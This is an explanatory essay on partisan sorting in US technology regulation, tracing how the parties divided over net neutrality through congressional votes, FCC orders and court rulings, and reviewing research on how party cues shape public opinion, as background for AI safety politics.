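# Partisan Sorting on Technology Regulation: Net Neutrality, Internet Privacy and the Prospects for AI Safety

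## What partisan sorting is and how it is measured

Partisan sorting happens when people's views on an issue come to line up with their party, whether or not those views become more extreme. Once an issue has sorted, how someone votes is a fair guide to what they think about it. Americans have sorted on abortion, gun laws and much else over the past half-century. Their politicians have also divided by party over technology rules, including net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic on equal terms) and limits on what those providers may do with customers' data. Artificial intelligence may be the next issue to divide the parties. Lawmakers are arguing over AI safety rules, meaning legal duties to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as testing, reporting or limits on release. The earlier disputes are the obvious basis for a forecast,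 but they are easy to misread because quite different changes in opinion can produce the same poll results.

### Sorting and polarisation

Polarisation is movement of opinion towards opposite extremes. It often accompanies sorting, but either can happen alone. In an invented example, pollsters ask whether phone companies should need permission before they sell a customer's location, and 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans say yes. Ten years later, 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say yes. If the two parties are the same size and everyone belongs to one of them, support across the country is still 60%. The answer now depends a good deal on party, although nobody need feel more strongly about the question than before.

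Partisan sorting is usually measured by the party gap, which is the percentage of Democrats who support a policy minus the percentage of Republicans who do. In the invented example, the gap grows from 0 to 40 percentage points.

In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, Morris Fiorina works through a similar exercise with an imaginary electorate of 300 people. The head counts below are his. The last column uses them to calculate the party gap, which is the share of Democrats who are liberal minus the share of Republicans who are.

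| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 40 |
| Polarisation only | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 40 |
| Sorting only | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 100 |
| Both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives | 100 |

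In the second row there are no longer any moderates, but the party gap is unchanged. In the third the gap reaches its maximum, although the country has exactly the same mix of opinion as in the second. The party gap is therefore a decent measure of how well sorted an issue is, but close to useless as a measure of polarisation.

The second row has real examples, or at least close ones. Fiorina (2024), in *Once More Unto the Breach*, points to civil rights between the late 1950s and early 1970s, when the Democratic Party included both the voters who most wanted further advances and those who most opposed them, with Republicans in between. The Vietnam War split Democrats in much the same way. Both disputes turned violent, but measuring the gap between the parties would have missed most of the conflict.

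Scholars dispute how much sorting and how much polarisation has happened in the United States. In *Has the American Public Polarized?*, Fiorina tests for polarisation by checking whether the middle is losing to the extremes. He finds that it is among members of Congress, activists and donors, but not among the general public. In the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, the share of Americans who call themselves moderate has barely changed since the 1970s. The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013), a reply to Fiorina, treats sorting and polarisation as two sides of one phenomenon, visible in most of the public and not just in an active minority.

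In the newest attempt to settle the matter, *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) found that Americans have both sorted and moved apart. They used answers to 14 policy questions from American election surveys between 1988 and 2024. An algorithm split each year's respondents into the two most distinct groups it could find, ignoring party membership. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the groups' average positions grew from 0.22 to 0.36, and effectively all the growth came between 2008 and 2020. Over the whole period, members of each group also became more likely to identify with the party one would expect.

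This is a serious challenge to Fiorina, though perhaps less serious than it looks. The distance between two such groups can grow because people hold more extreme views or because their views line up more consistently across issues. In an example from Young and colleagues, people who leaned right on other questions were not especially restrictive on abortion in 1988, but now they are. Fiorina had already argued that indices built from many issues make this growing consistency look like extremity. On half of the 14 issues, both groups moved in the same direction but at different speeds. None of the 14 questions concerns technology, so whichever side is right about the country in general, only polls on net neutrality or AI can show what has happened on those issues.

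### What a poll can show

Sorting is a change over time, so measuring it requires at least two surveys that ask the same question at different times. If a single poll found that 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favoured a rule, the parties might have moved apart last year, differed by that much since people first heard of the rule, or once been even further apart.

Even then, the cause is unclear, because a gap can widen in several ways. People can change their views, they can switch parties, or older voters with mixed views can die and be replaced by younger voters with more consistent ones. Only a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can distinguish the first two. Fiorina thinks the evidence favours the first explanation among voters, though abortion may be an exception, since some studies find that people switch parties over it. In Congress, the gap widens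 mostly through replacement, because members rarely change how they vote and lose their seats to people who vote differently.

The difference matters for judging whether voters follow their leaders. A Republican who drops support for a rule after Republican politicians attack it may be following them. A supporter of the rule who leaves the party over it plainly is not, yet both widen the gap. Timing provides some evidence. Fiorina finds that politicians and activists generally sort first and the attentive public later. Convention delegates were already diverging on abortion before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades more to separate. But this order does not prove that leaders caused voters to sort. *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (Levendusky 2010) points out that politicians who move apart also change how they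 frame issues and which ones they talk about, so trends alone cannot isolate the effect of the parties' positions. Isolating it requires experiments on party cues, the signals of where a party or its leaders stand.

Question wording also complicates measurement. Three long-running surveys, for example, ask Americans about abortion in different ways. The General Social Survey lists six circumstances, and the average respondent would allow abortion in about four. Gallup asks whether abortion should be legal under any circumstances, only under certain circumstances or under none, and about half of respondents choose the middle option. The American National Election Study offers four options of increasing permissiveness. All three find fairly stable opinion, but a party gap calculated from support for "always legal" may differ from one calculated from support for "legal after rape", which large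 majorities accept.

Technology questions are at least as sensitive to wording. If asked whether companies should keep personal data safe, nearly everyone will probably agree, which hides any disagreement about means. If asked whether "the federal government should fine companies" over the same data, some respondents will answer based on their views of federal power. If the proposal carries a president's name, the question partly measures feelings about the president. A change of wording between two surveys can therefore look like sorting when no one has changed their mind. Levendusky recounts how scholars in the 1970s reported that voters' opinions had grown more coherent since the 1950s, until critics traced the apparent improvement to new question wording.

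Two smaller choices also affect the measured gap. One is whether to include people with no opinion, who are numerous on obscure issues. If 30% of each party answers "don't know", a gap of 80% to 40% among those with a view shrinks to 56% to 28% among everybody. The other is whom to count as a partisan. As many as 40% of Americans call themselves independents, though many say they lean towards a party when pressed. Young and colleagues count these leaners as partisans, but Fiorina usually does not. Including leaners tends to narrow the gap because weaker partisans are less well sorted.

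### Counting votes in Congress

For legislators, the equivalent is the share of Democrats voting yes minus the share of Republicans voting yes on a roll call, a vote that records each member's choice by name. If 45 of 50 Democratic senators and 10 of 50 Republicans vote for a bill, the gap is 90 minus 20, or 70 points. If the Senate later voted on repealing that law, the same senators with the same opinions would produce a gap of minus 70. A negative gap means only that Republicans were more likely to vote yes, so interpreting it requires knowing what the bill would do.

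The gap between the parties is larger in roll-call votes than in surveys, for reasons that have little to do with conviction. A senator who votes must choose yes or no, and may choose out of party loyalty. Fiorina notes that party leaders also try to keep issues that divide their own members off the floor, so the votes that take place overstate how divided Congress is. On the same bill, the Senate can split almost entirely by party while Republican and Democratic voters differ by ten points, and part of that difference comes from how the gaps are measured.

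### How American technology rules come about

Congress can write a rule into law, which takes majorities in the House and Senate and the president's signature. A Senate minority can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate (a filibuster), which takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome. Few contested technology bills get that far, so agencies have made much of technology policy under older statutes.

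The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress created in the Communications Act of 1934, is the main agency regulating internet providers. The president nominates its five commissioners and picks the chair, and the Senate confirms the commissioners for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission* (2025) links big swings in the agency's policy to changes in its leadership, which follow the party holding the presidency. The statute leaves a lot of room for these swings. For instance, Title II allows utility-style regulation of common carriers, which are companies, such as telephone providers, that transmit other people's messages and do not originate them. Whether Title II covers internet access became the central legal question in the fight over net neutrality.

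The president's party usually gets its three seats on the FCC, but sometimes late. President Biden had no Democratic majority there until September 2023. In December 2026 the commission had two Republicans, one Democrat and two vacancies. President Trump had nominated Danielle Thumann Severs, who would have given Republicans a three-to-one majority. *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans' Package of Trump Nominees* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, held up the nomination because it was not paired with a Democrat's. Democratic senators had been asking for such pairings since the spring of 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026).

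The Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law, lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority in both houses, with the president's signature. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) describes the procedure. A member introduces a resolution of disapproval within 60 days of continuous session after the rule reaches Congress. If a Senate committee does not act on the resolution, 30 senators can remove it from the committee. Floor debate lasts at most ten hours, and the resolution cannot be amended or filibustered. Once it becomes law, the cancelled rule is treated as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form unless a new law authorises it.

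If a session of Congress ends early in the review period, the clock restarts in the next session. The Congressional Review Act is therefore most powerful just after the presidency changes parties, when a new majority can overturn its opponents' last rules. Congress has used it to overturn 43 rules: one in 2001–2002, 16 in 2017–2018, three in 2021–2022 and 23 in 2025–2026. All but three were overturned under Republican presidents. Each resolution under the act is a yes-or-no vote on a single rule, which makes the votes easy to count. But the resolutions also leave no room for compromise, which probably pushes members towards their party's side.

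States also make rules, often before the federal government does. Federal law can override those rules, which lawyers call preemption. Some federal laws set a floor, which lets states require more, while others set a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Suppose a state requires companies to obtain consent before selling personal data, and Congress then passes a law that requires only notice and preempts state rules. A member of Congress who votes for that law is voting both to create a federal privacy rule and to weaken privacy protection in that state.

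### Stricter for whom?

Which party wants stricter rules depends on whom the rules bind. A law that makes internet providers ask customers before selling their browsing records binds companies, while a law that makes the police get a warrant before seeing those records binds the government. Someone who mostly distrusts corporations may care a lot about the first and little about the second, and someone who mostly distrusts the state may feel the reverse, but both can honestly say they want strong privacy rules. A federal ban on state AI laws, a form of preemption, is strict towards state legislatures and lenient towards AI companies. A count of votes "for regulation" that combines all of these measures would therefore mean very little.

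Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from the United States, and much of it would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Measuring the party gap requires two parties that together cover most of politics. Young and colleagues call the United States a global outlier in having just two large parties of roughly equal size. In most democracies, a researcher would first have to choose which parties or blocs to compare, and the result would depend on that choice.

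## How politicians divided over net neutrality

Net neutrality rules usually forbid internet providers from blocking lawful websites, slowing them down (throttling), or selling web companies faster delivery to the provider's customers (paid prioritisation). In this dispute, "stricter" rules are those that place tighter limits on providers such as Comcast, Verizon and AT&T.

Much of the argument is about who pays internet providers. A provider connects households to web companies, and it can charge only the households or charge both, as a newspaper charges both readers and advertisers. *The Net Neutrality Debate in the United States* (Hart, 2011) describes supporters of net neutrality as wanting providers to charge only households, and opponents as wanting them to charge both. The question was fairly abstract until October 2005, when Edward Whitacre, head of the telephone company SBC, told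 an interviewer that it was "nuts" for Google, Yahoo or Vonage to expect to use his company's network for free. Vonage competed with SBC by selling phone calls over the internet.

Engineers disagreed too, including Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, who had together pioneered the protocols that carry internet traffic. Cerf, by then at Google, argued that the internet had flourished because nobody needed a network owner's permission to launch a new service. Kahn thought net neutrality rules would prevent improvements to the network itself. Neither argument is obviously left-wing or right-wing.

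### Why the fight centred on Title II

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. Providers of telecommunications services are common carriers under Title II and must serve all customers on equal terms. Information service providers fall outside Title II and can largely choose whom to serve and at what price. Net neutrality is close to common carriage for the internet, so whether the law can require it depends heavily on which category internet access belongs to.

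The FCC classed cable broadband as an information service in 2002, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice in 2005 in *Brand X*. In August 2005 the commission voted 4–0 to treat broadband over telephone lines the same way. Commissioners of both parties had taken broadband out of the part of the law that already required equal treatment. Any later commission that wanted to require equal treatment would have to find other legal authority or reverse the classification.

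Reclassifying broadband under Title II involves much more than net neutrality. Congress wrote Title II for telephone monopolies, and it lets the FCC regulate prices, among other things. Julius Genachowski, FCC chairman under President Obama, acknowledged in 2010 that full reclassification would impose dozens of new requirements on providers. He proposed applying six sections of Title II and waiving many of the others, but the companies and their allies in Congress called even that an overreach. Politicians could therefore consistently favour an open internet and oppose Title II.

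### Powell's four freedoms

Michael Powell, the Republican chairman of the FCC from 2001 to 2005, took roughly that position. In *Preserving Internet Freedom*, a speech at a law school conference in Colorado, Powell (2004) named four "Internet Freedoms" for consumers: to reach any legal content, run the applications they choose, attach their own devices, and get meaningful information about their service plans.

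He presented the freedoms as a challenge to the industry and did not propose to enforce them. He called the case for regulation "unconvincing and speculative" and said the government should interfere with private contracts only on strong evidence of abuse. But he also told companies that they could avoid later regulation by embracing openness, which was at least a mild threat.

In August 2005 the commission endorsed a revised version of the freedoms. According to Government Technology, the vote was unanimous under Kevin Martin, Powell's Republican successor, and Michael Copps, a Democrat, forcefully supported the statement. It created no enforceable rules. Converge Digest reported at the time that Martin was confident the market would uphold the principles without regulation.

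In March 2005, just before Powell left, the FCC made Madison River, a small telephone company in North Carolina, stop blocking its customers' calls over Vonage. It could do this under existing telephone law, but that law did not cover cable companies. So commissioners of both parties agreed later that year on principles that customers should be able to reach the content and run the applications they chose. The principles did not ban discrimination against particular content or applications, which Genachowski proposed adding in 2009. The commissioners also had not yet had to decide what to do about a large company that broke the principles.

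### The votes of 2006

Congress took up net neutrality as part of a bill about television. Telephone companies wanted to sell TV service under a single national franchise, without seeking approval from each local government as cable companies had. The House bill, written by the Texas Republican Joe Barton, also let the FCC fine internet providers up to $500,000 for violating broad open-internet principles, but the agency could only act on individual complaints, not write general rules. Democrats led by Ed Markey of Massachusetts wanted the law itself to ban discrimination by providers.

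The disagreement was narrower than the slogans suggested, since both sides accepted some federal enforcement. The amendment, *Net neutrality* (Markey, Boucher and colleagues, 2006), even opened by committing the United States to a "vibrant and competitive free market" for internet services.

In April the House Energy and Commerce Committee rejected Markey's amendment 34–22. *Net Neutrality Time on The Floor* (Mark 2006) reports that five Democrats voted against it, so the other 29 opponents were Republicans. A month later the House Judiciary Committee voted 20–13 for a different bill, sponsored by its Republican chairman, James Sensenbrenner of Wisconsin, and the Democrat John Conyers. It would have made discrimination by providers an antitrust violation. Six Republicans and all 14 Democrats voted for it. Hart attributes the result partly to a turf battle, because Barton's bill would have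 given the FCC some power over antitrust matters, and the Judiciary Committee wanted to keep that power with the Department of Justice.

Only Markey's amendment reached the House floor, where it lost 152–269 on 8 June. The House then passed Barton's bill without it, 321–101. Three weeks later the Senate Commerce Committee considered a similar amendment from Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, and Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, which failed on an 11–11 tie. Snowe was the only Republican to vote for it. In Internet News' *Senate Panel Kills Net Neutrality*, she warns that providers will "pick winners and losers", while the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Stevens, asks why the FCC should not be the arbiter until everyone knows what net neutrality is. The Democrat Ron Wyden then blocked the whole bill from the Senate floor, and Stevens could not find the 60 votes to overcome him.

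The table below shows the party gap in four votes. In each, a yes vote favoured stricter rules for providers. The breakdown of the House floor vote comes from Hart and from Wetmachine, a blog by a supporter of the amendment, and omits one independent who voted yes. The last row shows the Senate vote in May 2018 on a resolution to undo the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules. Its Democratic figure includes two independents who sat with the party.

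| Vote | Democrats (yes–no) | Republicans (yes–no) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Judiciary, May 2006 | 14–0 | 6–13 | 68 |
| House floor, June 2006 | 140–58 | 11–211 | 66 |
| Senate Commerce, June 2006 | 10–0 | 1–11 | 92 |
| Senate floor, May 2018 | 49–0 | 3–47 | 94 |

The first two gaps are nearly equal, but the parties split differently. In the Judiciary Committee, the Democrats were united and a third of Republicans voted with them. On the House floor, the Republicans were almost united and 29% of Democrats sided with them.

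The party gap grew by 28 points between the two floor votes because Democratic support rose from 71% in 2006 to 100% in 2018, while Republican support barely changed, from 5% to 6%. Some of the Democratic increase may reflect the difference between the chambers, since Democrats on the Senate committee were already unanimous in 2006. The two votes also differed in scope. Many House Democrats liked Barton's bill for reasons other than net neutrality. Bobby Rush of Chicago and Eliot Engel of New York both said they supported it because their constituents needed more competition in cable television. The 2018 resolution used the Congressional Review Act, so it dealt with only one rule.

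That resolution passed the Senate 52–47. Republicans controlled the chamber, but the act's procedure let Democrats force a vote. The House never voted on it, and the repeal stood.

### The gun owners and MoveOn

Outside Congress, the early supporters were much more mixed. Ed Markey's office (2006) listed eBay, Yahoo and Amazon as allies, along with the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Religious Broadcasters, the liberal campaign group MoveOn and Gun Owners of America. Their petition gathered over 250,000 signatures in less than a week and passed a million by June.

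The conservative members joined out of concern that internet providers could discriminate against their views. Roberta Combs, president of the Christian Coalition of America, said the proposed law would let a cable company whose directors supported abortion rights slow down an anti-abortion website. Opponents of net neutrality also sought support from Christian conservatives. A trade group, the US Internet Industry Association, claimed that a ban on selective service plans would eliminate Christian internet services and force pornography into family homes.

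None of this moved many Republican votes, and only 11 of 222 House Republicans backed Markey six weeks after his office published its list. Techdirt's *When Did Network Neutrality Become A Partisan Issue?*, a blog post from that year, said that news outlets were already reporting one defeat in Congress as a win for Republicans and a loss for Democrats. The post described the issue as too complicated for that treatment and called it unfortunate that both sides had reduced it to slogans. Conservative groups might have made it politically easier for Republicans to vote yes, but the party's leaders in both chambers and most conservative think tanks were opposed.

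### The FCC changes its mind

Congress has never passed a net neutrality law. In September 2010 Henry Waxman, a Democrat, tried to bring a net neutrality bill to the House floor, but he gave up when Joe Barton, a Republican, told him that Republicans would not support it. Waxman then said that the FCC must act if Congress could not. This left the decision to the FCC, where the president's party normally has three of the five votes.

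| Year | What the FCC did | Vote | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Ordered Comcast to stop interfering with file-sharing | 3–2, not on party lines | Overturned, 2010 |
| 2010 | Issued the first binding rules, without Title II | 3–2, party line | Mostly overturned, 2014 |
| 2015 | Issued stronger rules under Title II | 3–2, party line | Upheld, 2016 |
| 2017 | Repealed the 2015 rules | 3–2, party line | Upheld, 2019, except its ban on state rules |
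| 2024 | Restored rules under Title II | 3–2, party line | Overturned, 2025 |

The first of these cases began in 2007, when Comcast secretly disrupted transfers by customers who used the file-sharing service BitTorrent. Martin sided with the two Democratic commissioners against Comcast, while the other two Republicans dissented. One dissenter argued that the 2005 principles were guidance and not enforceable rules. In April 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed with Comcast that the FCC lacked the authority it had claimed.

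A month later, Genachowski proposed using parts of Title II. *FCC's Dishonest "Net Neutrality" Regulations* (2013), a Senate Republican Policy Committee briefing, calls the plan an attempt to fit the internet into a framework built for monopoly railroads. Thirty-seven Republican senators and 74 House Democrats urged Genachowski to abandon it. He turned instead to Section 706 of the 1996 act, which directs the FCC to speed up the spread of broadband. Republicans objected that Congress had meant the section to remove regulation. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination because they treated providers as common carriers, although the FCC still did not classify them that way.

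After that ruling, strong rules required either a new law or the use of Title II. In November 2014, Obama publicly urged the FCC to use Title II, and the commission's three Democrats voted to do so the following February. Two years later, when Donald Trump was president and the Republican Ajit Pai was chairman of the FCC, the commission reversed that decision.

The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 order and the 2017 repeal, even though they put the same service into opposite legal categories. Under a doctrine known as *Chevron*, judges at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court had found this law unclear in *Brand X*, so the court could accept either reading. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, two months after the Democrats restored the rules.

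In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, an appeals court in Cincinnati, interpreted the statute itself instead of deferring to the FCC, and held that the agency had no power to impose its 2024 rules. The court had already suspended the rules before they took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the FCC's reversals are over, since a future Democratic majority cannot simply adopt the other reading of the statute. Perkins Coie's *Why FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* considers it highly unlikely that the Supreme Court would have ruled differently. After the ruling, Jessica Rosenworcel, who led the FCC in 2024, asked Congress to pass a net neutrality law, according to Education Week's *FCC's 'Net Neutrality' Rules Struck Down* (2025).

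### Where the dispute stands in 2026

No federal ban on blocking or throttling is in force, although providers must still disclose how they manage traffic. Several states have their own bans. The FCC tried to stop them, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that attempt in 2019. By then, 39 states had introduced a bill or taken executive action, and six had enacted laws (MultiState, 2019).

The Trump administration is now using broadband grants to get around state net neutrality laws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, runs a large grant programme for building broadband networks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California BEAD Plan Delayed Again*, a state that takes the money must exempt any provider in the programme from its net neutrality law everywhere that provider operates in the state, not just on the lines the grant pays for.

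California has $1.4 billion at stake and the best-known state law. In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, van Schewick (2026), a Stanford law professor who campaigns for net neutrality, argued in September that the state should challenge the condition in court before accepting. She recalled that Verizon had throttled firefighters' connection during a huge wildfire in 2018. Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, reported that in November the state took the money but declared that it would stand by its laws. Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reported that a letter from California's utility regulator did not change the federal agency's position. Although the venue has changed, a Republican administration is still trying to free providers from rules that a Democratic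 state is trying to keep.

### Why the politicians split

Hart thinks opposition to net neutrality fitted easily with an argument Republicans already made, that regulation is bad and markets are good. The record supports this, since Powell in 2004, Barton in 2010 and Pai in 2016 all made much the same case against government control, under presidents of both parties. The dispute over utility regulation was also much older than the internet. It had continued through the deregulation of cable television in the 1980s, which opponents of net neutrality often cited as a success.

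Principle explains the Republicans' position better than the Democrats'. The Senate Republican Policy Committee points out that the FCC treated the internet as a lightly regulated information service under President Clinton, and that senators of both parties wrote in 1998 to support that approach. The 2005 vote was 4–0, 58 Democrats opposed Markey's amendment in 2006, and 74 objected to Title II in 2010. Given this record, it is hard to argue that principle required Democrats to take the position they eventually did.

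The conflict between industries is another possible explanation for the divide. Broadband providers and equipment makers such as Cisco opposed the rules, while Google, Amazon, eBay and Microsoft supported them. According to Hart's figures, the opponents spent far more on lobbying. In the first half of 2006, telephone companies and their allies spent $30.3 million on lobbying over telecoms reform, cable companies $12.2 million and internet companies $8.8 million. In the first quarter of 2010, opponents of net neutrality spent $19.7 million and supporters $4.7 million.

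Executives of the telephone and equipment companies gave mainly to Republicans, while Google was among the largest sources of money for Obama's 2008 campaign, at about $800,000. But companies also give to politicians who already agree with them, so the pattern does not confirm the suspicion that donations bought votes. That suspicion fits Rush fairly well, since he co-sponsored Barton's bill after a foundation tied to SBC gave $1 million to a community centre he had founded. It does not fit Charles Pickering, a Mississippi Republican. He had received $361,000 from telephone companies since 1989, the most of the four co-sponsors for whom Hart gives figures, yet in 2008 he joined Markey in sponsoring a net neutrality bill.

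Politicians also held out after companies had settled. In December 2006 AT&T accepted two years of net neutrality obligations to win approval for its merger with BellSouth. FCC chairman Martin opposed the concession until the last minute, and Hart remarks that Martin apparently cared more about preventing net neutrality than AT&T did. In August 2010 Google and Verizon proposed a compromise that would have covered wired broadband but not mobile networks, and it failed to bring the two camps closer. Industry money probably helped keep the issue alive and may explain some Democratic defections, but it does not explain the party divide well, because the better-funded side lobbied both parties and persuaded mostly one.

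Obama's support for net neutrality probably did not start the partisan split, because 95% of House Republicans voted against the Markey amendment when George W. Bush was president and Obama was a first-term senator. Republican support could hardly fall much further once Obama took office. His endorsement may have hardened the opposition and made the dispute far better known, though whether it affected the public is a separate question. In 2014 Senator Ted Cruz called net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet", which gave voters a reason to dislike the policy without explaining it. Karl Bode, a harsh critic of the Republicans, recalls in Techdirt that they accused Obama of undermining an independent agency and that a Senate committee investigated for two years.

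Obama and the activists around him probably had more effect on their own party than on Republicans. Hart describes Democrats as disunited at first but increasingly convinced that net neutrality could help them with voters. MoveOn ran advertisements against opponents of the rules, the party put net neutrality into its 2008 platform, and the campaign brought in donations. After the 2008 election, the party also had a president who had promised net neutrality. This fits the roll calls, in which mainly the Democrats changed.

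### Was it always bipartisan?

Some supporters of net neutrality deny that the parties split over it at all. New America's *Net Neutrality Has Always Been a Bipartisan Issue* (2018) argues that FCC chairmen of both parties protected net neutrality for 13 years until Pai broke with them. New America, a think tank, had an interest in making this argument because its technology arm was suing to overturn the repeal. Its account omits that Powell and Martin both expected voluntary principles to make rules unnecessary, and that Martin was in the minority among Republican commissioners in the Comcast vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why net neutrality hasn't always been a partisan issue* (2016) recounts that by 2006 Powell was describing net neutrality as an invitation to draw government into the internet. He later ran the cable industry's trade association. Republican opponents have also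 claimed bipartisanship, citing the House Democrats who objected to Title II in 2010.

New America's evidence from the states is stronger. After the 2017 repeal, six Republicans in the California Assembly voted for the state's net neutrality law, and Vermont's Republican governor ordered internet providers with state contracts to respect net neutrality. In Washington state, five Republicans sponsored the bill, and all but five of the Republicans in the state's House of Representatives voted for it. A few months later, 47 of the 50 Republicans who voted in the US Senate opposed bringing back similar protections nationwide. State legislators could support the rules without endorsing Title II, a stronger FCC or a policy associated with Obama, and many Republicans seem to have found them acceptable on those terms.

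## How party cues change opinion

Few voters read congressional voting records. A division in Congress spreads to the public only if people learn where their party stands and let that affect what they think. Political scientists broadly agree that party cues can change opinion, but they disagree about how large the effect is and how often voters instead choose leaders who already share their views.

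### Receiving, accepting and sampling

Much of the research starts from *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller. Zaller doubted that most people have settled opinions on most issues. He thought they have a jumble of "considerations", or reasons for leaning one way or the other, and put together an answer from these when somebody asks.

In Zaller's account, a politician's message affects what someone tells a pollster only if the person first receives it, which means both coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts it. Zaller thought people tend to reject messages that clash with their loyalties and values, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. An argument about the legal classification of broadband does not sound especially Democratic or Republican, so a Republican who hears it from an engineer may well accept it. The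 same argument is much easier to reject with Barack Obama's name attached. When a pollster calls, the person samples from the considerations they have accepted, and whatever they thought about most recently tends to come to mind first.

The chance that a message persuades someone is therefore the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. The table uses invented figures for an argument by Democratic politicians in favour of a new rule for phone companies.

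| Attention to politics | Receive it | Democrats who then accept | Republicans who then accept | Democrats persuaded | Republicans persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Middling | 50% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 80% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

Party makes no difference among people who ignore politics, because few of them hear the argument and those who do cannot tell which party is making it. Among the most attentive, the difference is 63 points. Democrats have the best chance of persuading the Republicans in the middle row, who follow the news enough to hear the argument but often miss its source.

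This would explain why politicians and the attentive public usually sort before everyone else, as Fiorina found. It also implies that attentive people will not divide if the parties' leaders agree, because nobody has a partisan reason to reject the message. Zaller found both patterns in opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both parties backed the war, more attentive liberals and conservatives were more likely to support it than less attentive ones. By 1970 the leaders had split, and liberals and conservatives were furthest apart among the most attentive.

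### Why unfamiliar issues are most open to cues

People have few considerations of their own about a new issue, so a single cue from their party can make up a large share of what comes to mind. Levendusky therefore expects leaders to have most of their effect while an issue is emerging. Once voters have absorbed the parties' positions, another speech from a leader changes little.

Technical difficulty adds to this. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes people falling back on mental shortcuts when an issue is too difficult for the public to assess. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen says people are more likely to follow their group when the thing they are judging is ambiguous enough to allow different readings and the group is relevant to it. Party membership, for example, isn't relevant to choosing kitchenware.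 Net neutrality meets both conditions fairly well, since the same rule can look like a curb on cable companies or a government takeover of the internet.

Scientists agree about both climate change and evolution, and many American conservatives doubt both. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but that following the news had no influence on their views of evolution. Presumably most people hear about evolution at church or school long before they hear politicians discuss it, whereas few grow up with a view on carbon emissions.

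But people are also less likely to hear party cues on obscure issues. A poll cited in *Preempting polarization* (Kashner and Stalinski, 2024) found that over 85% of American adults had heard little or nothing about net neutrality in 2015, when the FCC adopted its strongest rules on the issue. In Zaller's terms, these people might have readily accepted a cue, but most of them never received one. Because experiments show participants the cue, they can measure how people respond to a party's position once they know it, but not how many would have learned it on their own.

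### Party against policy

Cohen's experiments are the best-known evidence that party cues can outweigh the content of a policy. He gave strongly partisan students what looked like a newspaper report about a proposed state welfare programme. Half read about a programme more generous than any in existence, which paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added medical insurance, housing subsidies and college tuition. The others read about one harsher than any in existence, which paid $250 a month for at most 18 months. The report also said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the programme, or the reverse. After exclusions, 72 students rated it from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

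| Programme and its backers | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Conservatives gave their highest rating to the lavish programme when Republicans backed it, and liberals gave theirs to the harsh programme when Democrats backed it. The students said party had not influenced their views much. They rated the influence of the proposal's details at 5.71 out of 7, and that of the typical Democrat's or Republican's beliefs at 3.25.

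In a second study, 54 liberal students could tell the two welfare programmes apart and preferred the generous one, by 4.75 to 3.31, when the report did not mention parties. When it said that Democrats backed the harsh programme and Republicans the generous one, the preference reversed, to 5.00 for the harsh programme against 3.20 for the generous one. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare responded just as strongly to the party positions. Laziness does not explain the result, because in a third study conservatives who saw party positions reported reading as closely as those who did not, and remembered about as many details.

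Cohen's final study suggests that a cue changes what people think a policy is. He gave 49 liberal students a report on a job training programme and asked them to write an editorial about it, supposedly for real policymakers. Without a cue, 76% wrote in favour. Among students who read that Democrats opposed the programme, 71% wrote against it, and their notes made it sound stingier, with more references to things like menial work. Ted Cruz's label for net neutrality, "Obamacare for the Internet", would work in much the same way, because Republicans would infer from it what kind of policy net neutrality is as well as which side to take.

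Still, these were small groups of unusually committed students, and real parties are seldom 95% united on an unfamiliar proposal. Cohen had also mixed the parties' positions with quotations from politicians, so some students may have been responding to the politicians' arguments rather than their party's position. He checked this with 29 more liberals, who saw only the percentages. Their support for the generous programme fell substantially when they learned that Democrats opposed it, from 5.20 to 4.07, but this left them close to neutral.

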